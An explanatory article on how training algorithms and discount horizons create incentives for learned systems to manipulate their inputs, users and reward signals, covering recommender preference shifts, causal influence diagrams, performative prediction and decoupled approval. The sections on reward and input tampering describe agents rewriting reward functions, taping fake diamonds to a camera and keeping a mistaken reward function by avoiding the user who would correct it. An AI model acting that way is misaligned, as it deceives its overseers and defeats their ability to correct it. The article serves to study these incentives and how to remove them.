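# How the choice of training algorithm changes which variables a learned policy is pushed to manipulate

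## How a training process can reward a system for changing its own inputs and feedback

A training process runs a machine-learning system, scores its outputs, and adjusts the system to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Those outputs often affect what determines the score, such as the person giving ratings, the data that arrive next, or the software that records results. The system can then score better by changing these things, without improving at the task. How strongly training pushes the system to do this depends on both the score and the learning algorithm, which is the procedure that turns scores into adjustments.

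*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the running example of a news recommender whose designers measure it by how accurately it predicts what readers will click. The recommender can become more accurate by predicting better, by changing what its readers like, or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. People who have seen a fake news story tend to find it more believable afterwards, so a recommender that keeps showing a topic may end up with readers who reliably click on it. A site full of inflammatory stories attracts people with extreme views and puts off moderates, and if the people who stay click more uniformly, accuracy rises even though nobody has changed their mind. The designers wanted better predictions about the readers they had, but the accuracy figure does not distinguish between these three causes.

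Krueger and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's input or label distribution caused by the system's own outputs. A crash-prediction model trained on summer data also faces a distributional shift when it meets snowy roads, but that shift is not auto-induced because the model's outputs did not cause the snow. Auto-induced shift need not be harmful. A good collision alarm is meant to make drivers brake and so prevent the crashes it predicts.

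There is field evidence that feeds change the people who read them. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023; 4,965 of them completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of policy and news attitudes than those who stayed. They were also more likely to follow a conservative account (11.7%, against 8.0% of those who stayed). Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, partly because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram also found that replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one had no effect on political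 attitudes. The accounts people follow are part of the feed's later input, so a feed that changes whom people follow also changes its own input.

### What a system can change

Readers' tastes are one variable among several that a system's outputs can reach.

- The current label, meaning the outcome that the training process compares with the system's present output. A public forecast that an asset will rise can push the price up and so make itself correct.
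- The person giving feedback. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the rater a "cognitive state", covering preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the system's actions can alter and which determines how the rater scores whatever comes afterwards.
- Future inputs. People who use a language model adapt to it, and its answers affect which tasks they attempt next. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) contrasts this with the usual practice of testing models on a fixed set of prompts.
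- The mix of users, as when moderates leave the news site.
- The reward mechanism, meaning the code, sensors or procedures that turn behaviour into a recorded score. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, point out an awkward feature of this one: a modified mechanism might no longer penalise the system for having modified it.
- The next model's training data. Recommenders have long had this loop. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) cites a 2018 result by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, in which training on users who had already seen recommendations made behaviour more uniform without making it more useful to them. For language models, Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* considers developers who put one model's answers and written reasoning into the training data of later models, and treats this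 as a likely route for behaviours to carry over. The essay also takes up the objection that developers pick most such text because it led to success, whatever values it happens to express.

### The learning algorithms

In supervised learning, the training process gives the system an input, such as a reader's history, and compares its prediction with a label recording what actually happened, using a loss function to measure the error. It then adjusts the system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce that error. The standard theory assumes that every example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so today's prediction cannot influence tomorrow's example. A recommender that retrains on clicks produced by its own recommendations breaks that assumption, usually without anyone documenting it.

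Reinforcement learning is for systems whose outputs have consequences. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the usual vocabulary. At each step the system observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. For the recommender the state is the reader and their history, the action is the article it shows, and the reward might be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. A plain click predictor counts as a policy too, with predictions as its actions. The return adds up the rewards from a given moment on:

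$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the optimisation horizon, which is how many later steps of reward count when the algorithm credits an action. With γ = 0.99, a reward fifteen steps away is multiplied by 0.86. Training is myopic when γ = 0, because only the immediate reward counts.

The discount factor γ can determine whether a system gets a higher return by changing a reader's tastes. Suppose one article has a 50% chance of a click today and doesn't change the reader's tastes, so a click tomorrow is also 50% likely. Another has only a 40% chance today but changes those tastes so that a click tomorrow is 70% likely. Over the two days, the expected returns are 0.5 + 0.5γ and 0.4 + 0.7γ, so the second article has the higher return when γ is above 0.5.

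Many recommenders and advertising systems use a simpler set-up, the contextual bandit, which assumes that the next visitor and page do not depend on what the system showed before. This assumption may not hold in practice, because what the system shows people may affect whether they return and which pages they visit.

Algorithms differ in how they turn rewards into a policy. Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters θ directly. They run the policy π, record what it did, and make each action more probable in proportion to the return that followed:

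$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here α sets the size of the step. Programmers usually subtract a baseline such as the average return, so that actions with worse-than-average results lose probability. Q-learning works through a table or network of estimates instead. Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards, and each new experience corrects it, with η as the step size and s′ as the state that follows:

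$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The policy then mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, and now and then a random one so as to explore.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines *on-policy* and *off-policy* methods in terms of a behaviour policy, which generates the data, and a target policy, which the algorithm is trying to improve. On-policy methods use one policy for both, while off-policy methods allow two. The basic policy gradient is on-policy. Q-learning is off-policy because its update uses the value of the best next action, even when the system explored a worse one. *Learning to Play* (2026) considers this more efficient, since a poor exploratory move does not lower the estimate for the step before it.

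In online training, the system's current outputs generate its next training data, while in offline training the data are fixed before training starts. Learning a better policy from someone else's fixed records requires off-policy methods, but off-policy methods can also learn online. In the general recipe for Q-learning in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for example, the system keeps acting, stores what happens in a buffer, and learns off-policy from old and new experience together. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the term "off-policy" whether a system influences its own training data. The term "batch RL" is also ambiguous, because according to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), it sometimes means offline training and sometimes means methods that still gather new data between rounds.

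### Why no intention is needed

The policy-gradient formula includes the state, the action and the return, but not how the action raised the return. Suppose a recommender rewarded for accuracy happens, by chance, to show a run of angry articles. Some moderates leave, the remaining readers are easier to predict, and the returns after those articles are higher. The update makes such articles more likely, just as it would if they had suited the readers better. "Training pressure" here means the tendency of an algorithm's updates to make a behaviour more likely because of its effect on a given variable. The term does not imply that the system wants anything, and the system need not represent the departing readers.

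Training updates reinforce actions that correlate with reward, even when those actions did not cause it. For example, an article that goes out on a heavy news day gets credit for clicks it did not cause. Many of these accidental correlations average out over varied data, but a correlation that the system's own policy creates can persist.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues more generally that training strengthens whatever internal patterns led to the selected behaviour, including patterns aimed at something that merely accompanies selection. *Reward is not the optimization target* had argued similarly that, in policy-gradient methods that learn without a predictive model of their environment, reward reinforces the computations that led to it, and the resulting system need not have reward as its goal. Both essays also imply a limit on the pressure, since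 training cannot reinforce behaviour that never occurs during it. Many current language models probably finish reinforcement learning without certain tricks that would have earned reward, because they never happened to try them.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues separate three claims that people often conflate when they use the word "incentive". One is that an incentive for a behaviour is *present*, meaning that the behaviour would improve the score. For the recommender, the incentive to drive readers away is present whenever some kinds of reader are easier to predict than others. This depends on the readers and the accuracy measure, not on the training algorithm.

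An incentive is *revealed* to an algorithm if, given enough capacity and training, the algorithm would learn the incentivised behaviour more often than chance. If a recommender's updates depend only on the error of each prediction when it is made, the recommender gets no credit for making its readership easier to predict next month. The incentive to do so is then hidden, meaning that it exists but doesn't affect what the algorithm learns. Adding a procedure that runs several recommenders side by side, compares their accuracy after a while, and copies the best one reveals the incentive, because a recommender that has reduced its share of hard-to-predict readers will tend to win the comparison.

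An incentive is *pursued* if the trained system acts on it. A system can fail to pursue a revealed incentive. The network may be too small to learn which articles make people leave, or changing the interests of the readers who stay may bring more reward.

This makes ordinary monitoring hard to interpret. A stable readership could mean that the algorithm hides the incentive, or that the model was too weak to act on it, in which case a larger model trained the same way might behave differently. Readers can also change for reasons that training never rewarded. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues shows that X's feed changed people's attitudes, but it doesn't show whether training favoured those changes because they raised engagement or whether they were a by-product.

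### The same reward, different pressures

Two algorithms with the same reward can push a policy towards different variables. Suppose two recommenders get one point per click, but one is trained with a discount factor of γ = 0 and the other with γ close to 1. Training pushes the first to get the next click, and a misleading headline is a good way to do that. Carroll and colleagues (2024) use clickbait to show that some influence increases reward even when only the immediate reward counts. The second recommender may learn to avoid clickbait, since disillusioned readers click less later, but it can gain reward by slowly changing their tastes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that long-horizon training gives a direct incentive to shift preferences so that they become easier to satisfy.

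These recommenders can fairly be said to have different goals, because the discount factor γ is part of the objective. But the claim does not depend on γ. Krueger and colleagues kept the performance measure the same, added a round of selection among learners, and got recommenders that changed their readers' interests faster and further. They conclude that a performance metric specifies what a system should achieve, and the choice of algorithm helps determine how the system achieves it.

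*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest credits a recommendation with the discounted saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it during a session. Engagement and retention rose in live tests, and the company has deployed the framework across its home feed, related pins, search and notifications. The motive is reasonable, since optimizing for immediate clicks can leave people less inclined to come back. But crediting a recommendation for a user's later actions also rewards any change in the user that leads to those actions, and a rise in retention isn't enough to tell whether the recommendations matched users' interests better or changed those interests.

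Pinterest's method also works with ordinary supervised models, because the training target can include the later behaviour. Determining the horizon therefore requires checking what the labels contain, since it can't be inferred from the name of the algorithm.

### Removing an incentive and rewarding constancy

Penalizing a recommender whenever readers' preferences change gives it an incentive to keep those preferences fixed, which is often worse than giving it no incentive to influence them. Suppose a well-argued article would change a reader's mind about nuclear power. A recommender with no incentive to influence the reader's opinions would show the article if it were otherwise a good recommendation. The penalty would give it a reason to withhold the article, or to follow it with material that undoes the effect. Krueger and colleagues prefer removing the incentive because they think people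 should remain free to change their views in response to good arguments and evidence.

Scoring everything by the preferences a person had at the start can cause a similar problem. Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that such a system may steer people back to views they have since given up for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose a softer penalty, which applies when users' preferences shift away from how they would have changed without the recommender's interference. This allows for natural change, but the score still depends on users' preferences, and someone has to estimate how those preferences would have developed.

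A system with no incentive to influence people can still influence them as a side effect of doing something else. Farquhar and colleagues, who use causal diagrams to remove such incentives from the objective, say their approach is safe only if the variable is *stable*, meaning that unmotivated side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling. They suggest that people's political beliefs might be stable in this sense. The results from X give mixed support for this suggestion. Seven weeks of an existing feed did not change partisanship or hostility between the parties, but it did change opinions on the war in Ukraine and on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump.

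## Tracing which variables an objective gives a reason to control

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem that lets a reviewer check, before any training, which variables a system could change to raise its score. Everitt, Carey and colleagues worked out the theory behind this check in *Agent Incentives* (2021). *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists later uses of this family of diagrams, including to analyse reward tampering, recommenders that polarise their users, and deception.

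The diagram has three kinds of node. Squares are decision nodes, which represent what the system chooses, such as which article to show. Diamonds are utility nodes, which represent the quantities that training adds up and maximises. Circles are chance nodes, which represent everything else. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means that one variable may directly affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square marks something the system can observe when it chooses. Arrows may not form a loop, so a variable that changes over time, such as a reader's interests, needs a new node at each step.

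### The control-incentive criterion

The test is to start at the decision and follow the arrows forward. A diagram admits an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if a directed path runs from the decision D through X to a utility node U:

$$D \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow X \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow U$$

An objective based on clicks gives the recommender a reason to control a variable only if its choice of articles can affect the variable and the variable can affect clicks. A reader's tastes before their first visit may strongly affect clicks, but no article can change them. An article may change what the reader talks about at dinner, but the recommender gains nothing from that change if no click depends on the conversation.

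The formal definition imagines changing X alone. Given the observations $\mathbf{pa}^D$ available at the decision, there is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,]$$

Here $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under decision d, while everything else stayed as usual. In the recommender example, X is the reader's opinions and d is the decision to show an inflammatory article. The reader would then get the usual article but hold the opinions that the inflammatory one would have produced. If the expected number of clicks differs from the usual number, the objective gives the recommender a reason to influence opinions, separate from the article's other effects.

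Everitt, Carey and colleagues proved that no test using only the arrows can do better than the path test. There can be no incentive without a path, whatever the numbers behind the arrows. Any path produces an incentive under at least one set of numbers, though the real numbers may not produce one. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can rule out an incentive but can never establish one. A diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive would be, so a path that adds one click in a million looks the same as a path that doubles the number of clicks.

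The theorem covers diagrams with a single decision. A long interaction can still fit if we treat the choice of a whole policy as the one decision, or if we hold the later policy fixed and analyse the current action. A path does not show that the system intends anything. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, from a control incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over the variable.

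### The recommender, scored in two ways

Suppose the recommender sees a record of a reader's past clicks and shows an article. The reader forms an impression of it and clicks or doesn't. The article may also change the reader's interests and the chance that they return tomorrow, when the recommender chooses again. The two columns below describe the same world and differ only in which clicks count towards the score.

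| Variable | Only the current click counts | All later clicks count too |
|---|---|---|
| Interests before the article | No incentive; the article can't affect them | No incentive, for the same reason |
| Immediate impression of the article | Incentive: article → impression → click | Incentive |
| Current click | Incentive | Incentive |
| Interests afterwards | No incentive; no path to the score | Incentive: article → interests → later click |
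| Whether the reader returns | No incentive | Incentive: article → return → later click |
| Click record seen tomorrow | No incentive | Incentive, through tomorrow's choice of article |
| Later clicks | No incentive | Incentive |

The short horizon removes four incentives and leaves only the incentive to control the reader's impression, for example with a misleading headline. The article may still change the reader's interests, but only as a side effect.

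The click record is a special case because it affects the score only through the recommender's own next choice. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that when a variable affects the score only through the system's own later actions, the only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. For example, a recommender might show an unusual article just to find out whether the reader likes such articles.

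Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, draw a similar diagram for recommenders that maximise long-term engagement. They use the term *user tampering* for the behaviour that could be rewarded through the path via users' later interests. They also show that a reviewer could easily miss this path. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics, even though their click records are identical. A diagram containing only the click record therefore omits the students' interests, and so omits the path that the reviewer should worry about.

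One redesign keeps the long horizon but changes the utility node. Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the reader's original preferences. Changes to the real reader's opinions then have no path to the score, but the recommender still has an incentive to choose articles that the model expects the reader to like. If the model's training data come from people already influenced by earlier posts, however, its predictions will include the effects of that influence. The suggested remedy is to predict how many clicks each post would get on its own. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) later re-examined this design in *Discovering Agents* and found that the way people update can still affect the scoring model, and through it the recommender's policy.

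### Tampering with the reward function or with its inputs

So far we have assumed that the click counter works. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues add the scoring process to the diagram, which lets them distinguish two ways of corrupting a reward. At time $t$, the state of the world is $S_t$ and the installed reward function has parameters $\Theta_t$, so the recorded reward is $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$. The designers hope that the installed parameters match the ones they intended, $\Theta_*$.

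Reward-function tampering changes $\Theta_t$ by breaking the conditions the designers relied on, for instance by rewriting the reward function's code or manipulating the feedback that updates the function. Input tampering leaves the function unchanged but gives it false information about the world. For example, a self-driving car tampers with an input if it exploits a GPS bug to appear to be at its destination.

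The running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the installed reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Stepping on the user's square corrects the mistake. Two other squares flip rewards between −1 and +1, one for rocks and the other for diamonds. An agent that maximises recorded reward sets both to +1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds. In the diagram, the path that creates this incentive runs from the action through the next reward function to the next reward.

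### Judging the future by the current reward function

The remedy they analyse in most detail is current-reward-function optimisation, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-rewriting programs. At step k of an m-step episode, an ordinary agent maximises the left-hand sum below, while the modified agent maximises the right-hand one.

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

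The modified agent differs only in the subscript of Θ. It predicts where each plan would lead and evaluates those futures with its current reward function. This removes the direct path, because an action at step k cannot affect $\Theta_k$, which was already set, and later reward functions no longer score the present plan.

The agent can still have an indirect incentive to control its reward function, because tomorrow's reward function determines what it does tomorrow, while today's reward function evaluates the results. An agent that takes this into account has an incentive to preserve its current reward function, including any mistakes in it. In the grid, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks.

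To remove this path as well, the agent can plan as if its current reward function would determine all its later actions, even though it won't. This agent doesn't avoid the user or touch the squares that flip the rewards, and it ends up gathering diamonds. It also has no incentive to seek out the correction, so it gets corrected only if its route takes it past the user. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call the preserving design *TI-considering* and the indifferent one *TI-ignoring*, where TI stands for time-inconsistency, the change of plan that follows a change of reward function. The indifferent design leaves people free to make changes but guards less well against accidental corruption.

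These results rest on three assumptions about what is missing from the diagram:

- The reward function is *private*, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties can read it, the agent may gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- The reward function is *state-based*. It evaluates the state of the world and takes no account of which reward function is installed at the time.
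- The reward function is *uninformative* about how the world will develop. Only the TI-considering design needs this. The assumption fails if, say, a user's reaction to a changed reward function would reveal something useful.

### Other protections and their assumptions

Another approach, *direct learning*, lets the agent plan for corrections without giving it a reason to steer them. It treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and whatever the user provides as evidence about it. The agent can't change the fact, so its remaining incentive is to make the evidence more informative. That is usually welcome, but it could lead the agent to interrogate the user forcefully. The designer must also specify how the evidence, including any the agent has corrupted, relates to the user's intentions. The agent can't learn this relation from experience because it never observes the intended reward.

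The *counterfactual* version uses the reward function that the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. This requires a good prediction of what the user would have done, and the user must make updates in the same way in the real and imagined cases. The agent may ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

For input tampering, the grid has a variant in which the agent can add fake diamonds to what its camera shows, like small pictures taped to the lens. A reward based on the latest image pays for the pictures. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues consider two remedies:

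- A *history-based* reward uses the whole record of observations and actions. Some reward of this kind always solves the problem, provided that a deterministic policy exists that reliably does the task, because the reward can pay out only while the agent follows that policy. A designer who could write such a reward would normally just program the policy.
- A *belief-based* reward uses the agent's internal estimate of the state of the world. An agent that predicts its future observations well has to keep track of which diamonds are real, since the fakes can come off the lens. The guarantee assumes a fixed reward function, a private predictive model and an agent that plans as if its current model will stay in use. The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is done.

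The paper models online training and leaves offline training for later work. Its guarantees also cover only incentives, so they don't rule out harmful side effects or a badly chosen reward.

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of these remedies don't transfer to the users of a recommender, even though users' reactions determine the reward. The reward function is a fixed rule, such as one point per click, and the user is part of the world that the rule scores. Changing a user's interests changes how the world responds but not the rule. The TI-considering, direct-learning and counterfactual designs all require that the hidden parameters not affect the next state, but a user's interests do affect it, because they produce the clicks that the recommender records and learns from.

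The TI-ignoring approach avoids this objection. In a recommender, it means scoring articles with a frozen model of the reader. Like any score based on a person's initial preferences, this score goes out of date when the person changes for reasons unrelated to the recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider it an open problem to distinguish such changes from those the recommender caused.

### Drawing what the algorithm optimises

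This analysis depends on using the right causal diagram, and a diagram that accurately describes the world can be the wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. In the real causal structure, pushing changes the person's position, which lets the agent get the larger reward, so an ordinary agent pushes.

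Now suppose training scores each plan as though the person stayed on the path whatever the agent did. Pushing the person in would still clear the path, but it no longer raises the score, so the trained agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way. A reviewer who diagrammed only the physical situation would report an incentive that training had removed. A reviewer could also make the reverse mistake, by diagramming what the designers hoped for and missing a causal path that the algorithm does optimise.

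*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies systems whose actions a supervisor can override. Its diagrams depict the structure that a learning algorithm optimises, which may differ from the structure that generates its data. For algorithms that search directly for the highest total reward, the diagram includes the override's effect on what happens. For Q-learning, the diagram shows the chosen actions going ahead unmodified, even though the supervisor overrides actions in the same way during training in both cases.

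Krueger and colleagues distinguish between present and revealed incentives. A diagram of the world with the performance measure as its utility node shows which incentives might be present. To find out which of these an algorithm could reveal, we need a diagram of what the algorithm optimises.

Experiments can help find the right diagram. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In their example, a mouse on an icy grid usually finds cheese to the right. If the experimenters move most of the cheese to the left and the mouse learns to go left, this is evidence that the mouse's direction is a decision and the cheese its objective. A trained policy with frozen parameters will not adapt, so for most reinforcement-learning systems the test has to include retraining. By this definition, the agent is the training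 process and usually not the policy it produces. The proof that such experiments recover the correct diagram assumes that agents respond optimally to every change, which real training only approximates.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use a similar comparison to define when a recommender exploits user tampering. It does so if it makes at least one recommendation that the same learning process would not have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. Researchers can run that comparison in a simulator, but they can't stop articles from influencing real readers.

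### Deriving incentives from the update rule

Even someone who draws a diagram carefully assumes that the algorithm maximises the diagram's utility node. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) ask in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* how to tell from an algorithm's code which function it optimises, if any, and they use an example to show that knowing the feedback function isn't enough to settle this.

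A system can take an honest action or a tampering action. A supervisor's true scores are 1 for the honest action and 0 for the tampering action, but carrying out the tampering action adds 10 to whatever score the system records at that step. Q-learning on the action just taken receives a reward of 1 for honesty and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper.

A variant called decoupled approval, which has its own section later, draws two actions independently from the policy, carries out one and asks for a score on the other. Asking about tampering doesn't affect whether the extra 10 appears, so no causal path leads from the question to the corruption. At any given moment, asking about the honest action scores 1 more on average than asking about tampering. But Q-learning with decoupled approval still usually settled on tampering.

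This happens because the policy influences both draws and changes during training. While the tampering estimate is higher, the system mostly takes and queries the tampering action, recording a score of 10. When it occasionally queries the honest action instead, it records 11, so the honest estimate slowly rises. Once the honest estimate exceeds the tampering estimate, the system switches to mostly taking and querying the honest action. The bonus then disappears, the recorded score drops to 1, and frequent updates quickly lower the honest estimate. The tampering estimate stays high because it now gets few updates, so the policy switches back to tampering.

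The correction divides each update by the probability of asking that question, so that rare questions count for more. Uesato and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times from random starting estimates, keeping the supervisor's scores the same throughout. With the correction, 98% of runs favoured the honest action on more than four-fifths of steps, compared with 15% without it and none with ordinary Q-learning.

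They therefore define incentives by how the algorithm changes the policy. Let δ(s, a) be approval, a supervisor's score for action a in state s that already includes the action's expected later consequences. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy after t updates.

An algorithm creates a *convergence incentive* for a policy π if the policy being trained, $\pi_t$, converges to π with probability 1. The incentive is aligned if π also maximises true approval in every state.

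An *update incentive* concerns the direction of each step. With θ for the policy's parameters, an algorithm has aligned update incentives if, for every state s and step t,

$$\bar R_s(\bar\theta_{t+1}) \ge \bar R_s(\theta_t), \qquad \bar R_s(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}[\delta(s,a)]$$

where $\bar\theta_{t+1}$ is the average of the parameters that the next update might produce. In words, the average update must not lower true approval in any state, even if the recorded feedback is corrupt.

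Convergence incentives describe the limit of training and ignore exploration and generalisation. They are also hard to prove for neural networks, because training may stop at a suboptimal solution. Update incentives apply from the first step and are closer to what "training pressure" means here, but they describe the average update, so a single noisy update can still reinforce tampering.

Uesato and colleagues see the two levels of analysis as complementary. Diagrams help researchers find designs, and working through the updates tests the assumptions behind them. More complex training systems need more of this testing, because many reweight their examples, combine several loss functions or run a slower optimiser around the main one, and any of these can change what the whole procedure optimises.

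## Supervised learning on fixed data, and what repeated retraining changes

Supervised learning on a fixed dataset puts no pressure on a model to change its labels or inputs, because nothing the model outputs can change them. Given recorded inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, training searches for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

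Only the prediction $f_\theta(x_i)$ depends on θ, so training treats the inputs and labels as constants. Suppose a loan model predicts a 90% chance of default for someone who borrowed in 2019 and repaid. Nobody in 2019 saw that prediction, so it can't have affected the repayment. The only way to reduce the loss on this example is to predict a lower chance of default. In a causal diagram of this training process, no path runs from the prediction to the label.

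Training on fixed data does not push a model to influence its labels, because the labels are set before the model makes its predictions. Supervised learning does not guarantee this timing. If an annotation tool shows people the model's suggested label before they enter their own, a confident suggestion may sway them, and the labels then depend on the model. Fixed data can also contain the effects of an earlier model's predictions, but training does not reward a new model for causing them.

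### What deployment adds

Once a model is in use, people act on its predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant its model rates as risky. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, so the applicant is more likely to default, and any default goes into the data used to train the next model. This is performative prediction, in which the deployed model changes the distribution it is scored on.

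Perdomo and colleagues describe the effect with a *distribution map*, D(θ). For each setting of the parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of inputs and outcomes that would follow from deploying that model. In the bank's case it covers who applies, what they write on the form and who repays. The *performative risk* of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

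A designer might mean two different things by a good model in this setting. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. A *performatively stable* model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta) \qquad\qquad \theta_{PS} = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

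In the left-hand formula, changing θ changes both the predictions and the data. In the right-hand formula, the search tries out other predictions while the data stay as they are. Ordinary retraining works in the second way. It collects data under the current model $\theta_t$, fits the best model to those data, deploys it, and starts again:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

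### A forecast that moves its own outcome

The two can be far apart, as a small example shows. Suppose a service publishes a forecast θ of the percentage by which an asset's price will rise next month. Buyers partly follow the forecast, so the average rise is 1 + 0.5θ. A higher forecast also attracts more traders, whose trading steadies the price, so the variance of the rise is 2 − 0.5θ. The forecast ranges from 0 to 3, and the loss is the squared error.

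The average outcome is the forecast that minimizes squared error on any fixed set of data. Retraining therefore replaces θ with 1 + 0.5θ. Starting from 0, retraining gives forecasts of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. When the forecast is 2, the average rise is also 2, so the forecast is right on average and retraining doesn't change it. The remaining loss is the variance, which is 1.

Now suppose someone minimises the deployed loss directly. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

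$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = (1 - 0.5\theta)^2 + (2 - 0.5\theta) = 3 - 1.5\theta + 0.25\theta^2$$

This is lowest at θ = 3, where the loss is 0.75.

| Forecast θ | Average rise | Squared bias | Variance | Deployed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 2 (stable) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 (optimal) | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The optimal forecast is half a point too high on average. Exaggerating makes the outcome less variable, and the lower variance reduces the expected loss by more than the bias increases it.

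Retraining also moved the market from an average rise of 1 to an average rise of 2, while the deployed loss fell from 3 to 1. Training was not selecting forecasts for their effect on the price, although those figures alone could suggest that it was. A run that starts from 3 instead shows this, because retraining goes to 2.5, 2.25 and back towards 2 while the deployed loss rises from 0.75 to 1.

### When retraining converges

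Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles at a single stable point if changes to the model don't shift the data too much.

- *Sensitivity*, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model changes. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) must be at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
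- *Joint smoothness*, β, limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. If the parameters or the data point move by some amount, the slope changes by at most β times that amount.
- *Strong convexity*, γ, requires the loss to curve upwards at least as sharply as a parabola whose second derivative is γ. The loss then has one well-defined minimum, which stays roughly where it is when the data shift slightly.

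If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. If two deployed models differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε. This changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ, which moves the minimum of a loss with curvature γ by at most εβ/γ. When εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining therefore brings any two starting points closer together.

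For squared error on a single number, β and γ are both 2, so the theorem guarantees that the asset forecast converges if ε < 1. This condition holds if the forecast only shifts and rescales a fixed source of noise, because ε is then at most about 0.61 on the range from 0 to 3. The distance to 2 halves every round, slightly faster than the theorem guarantees.

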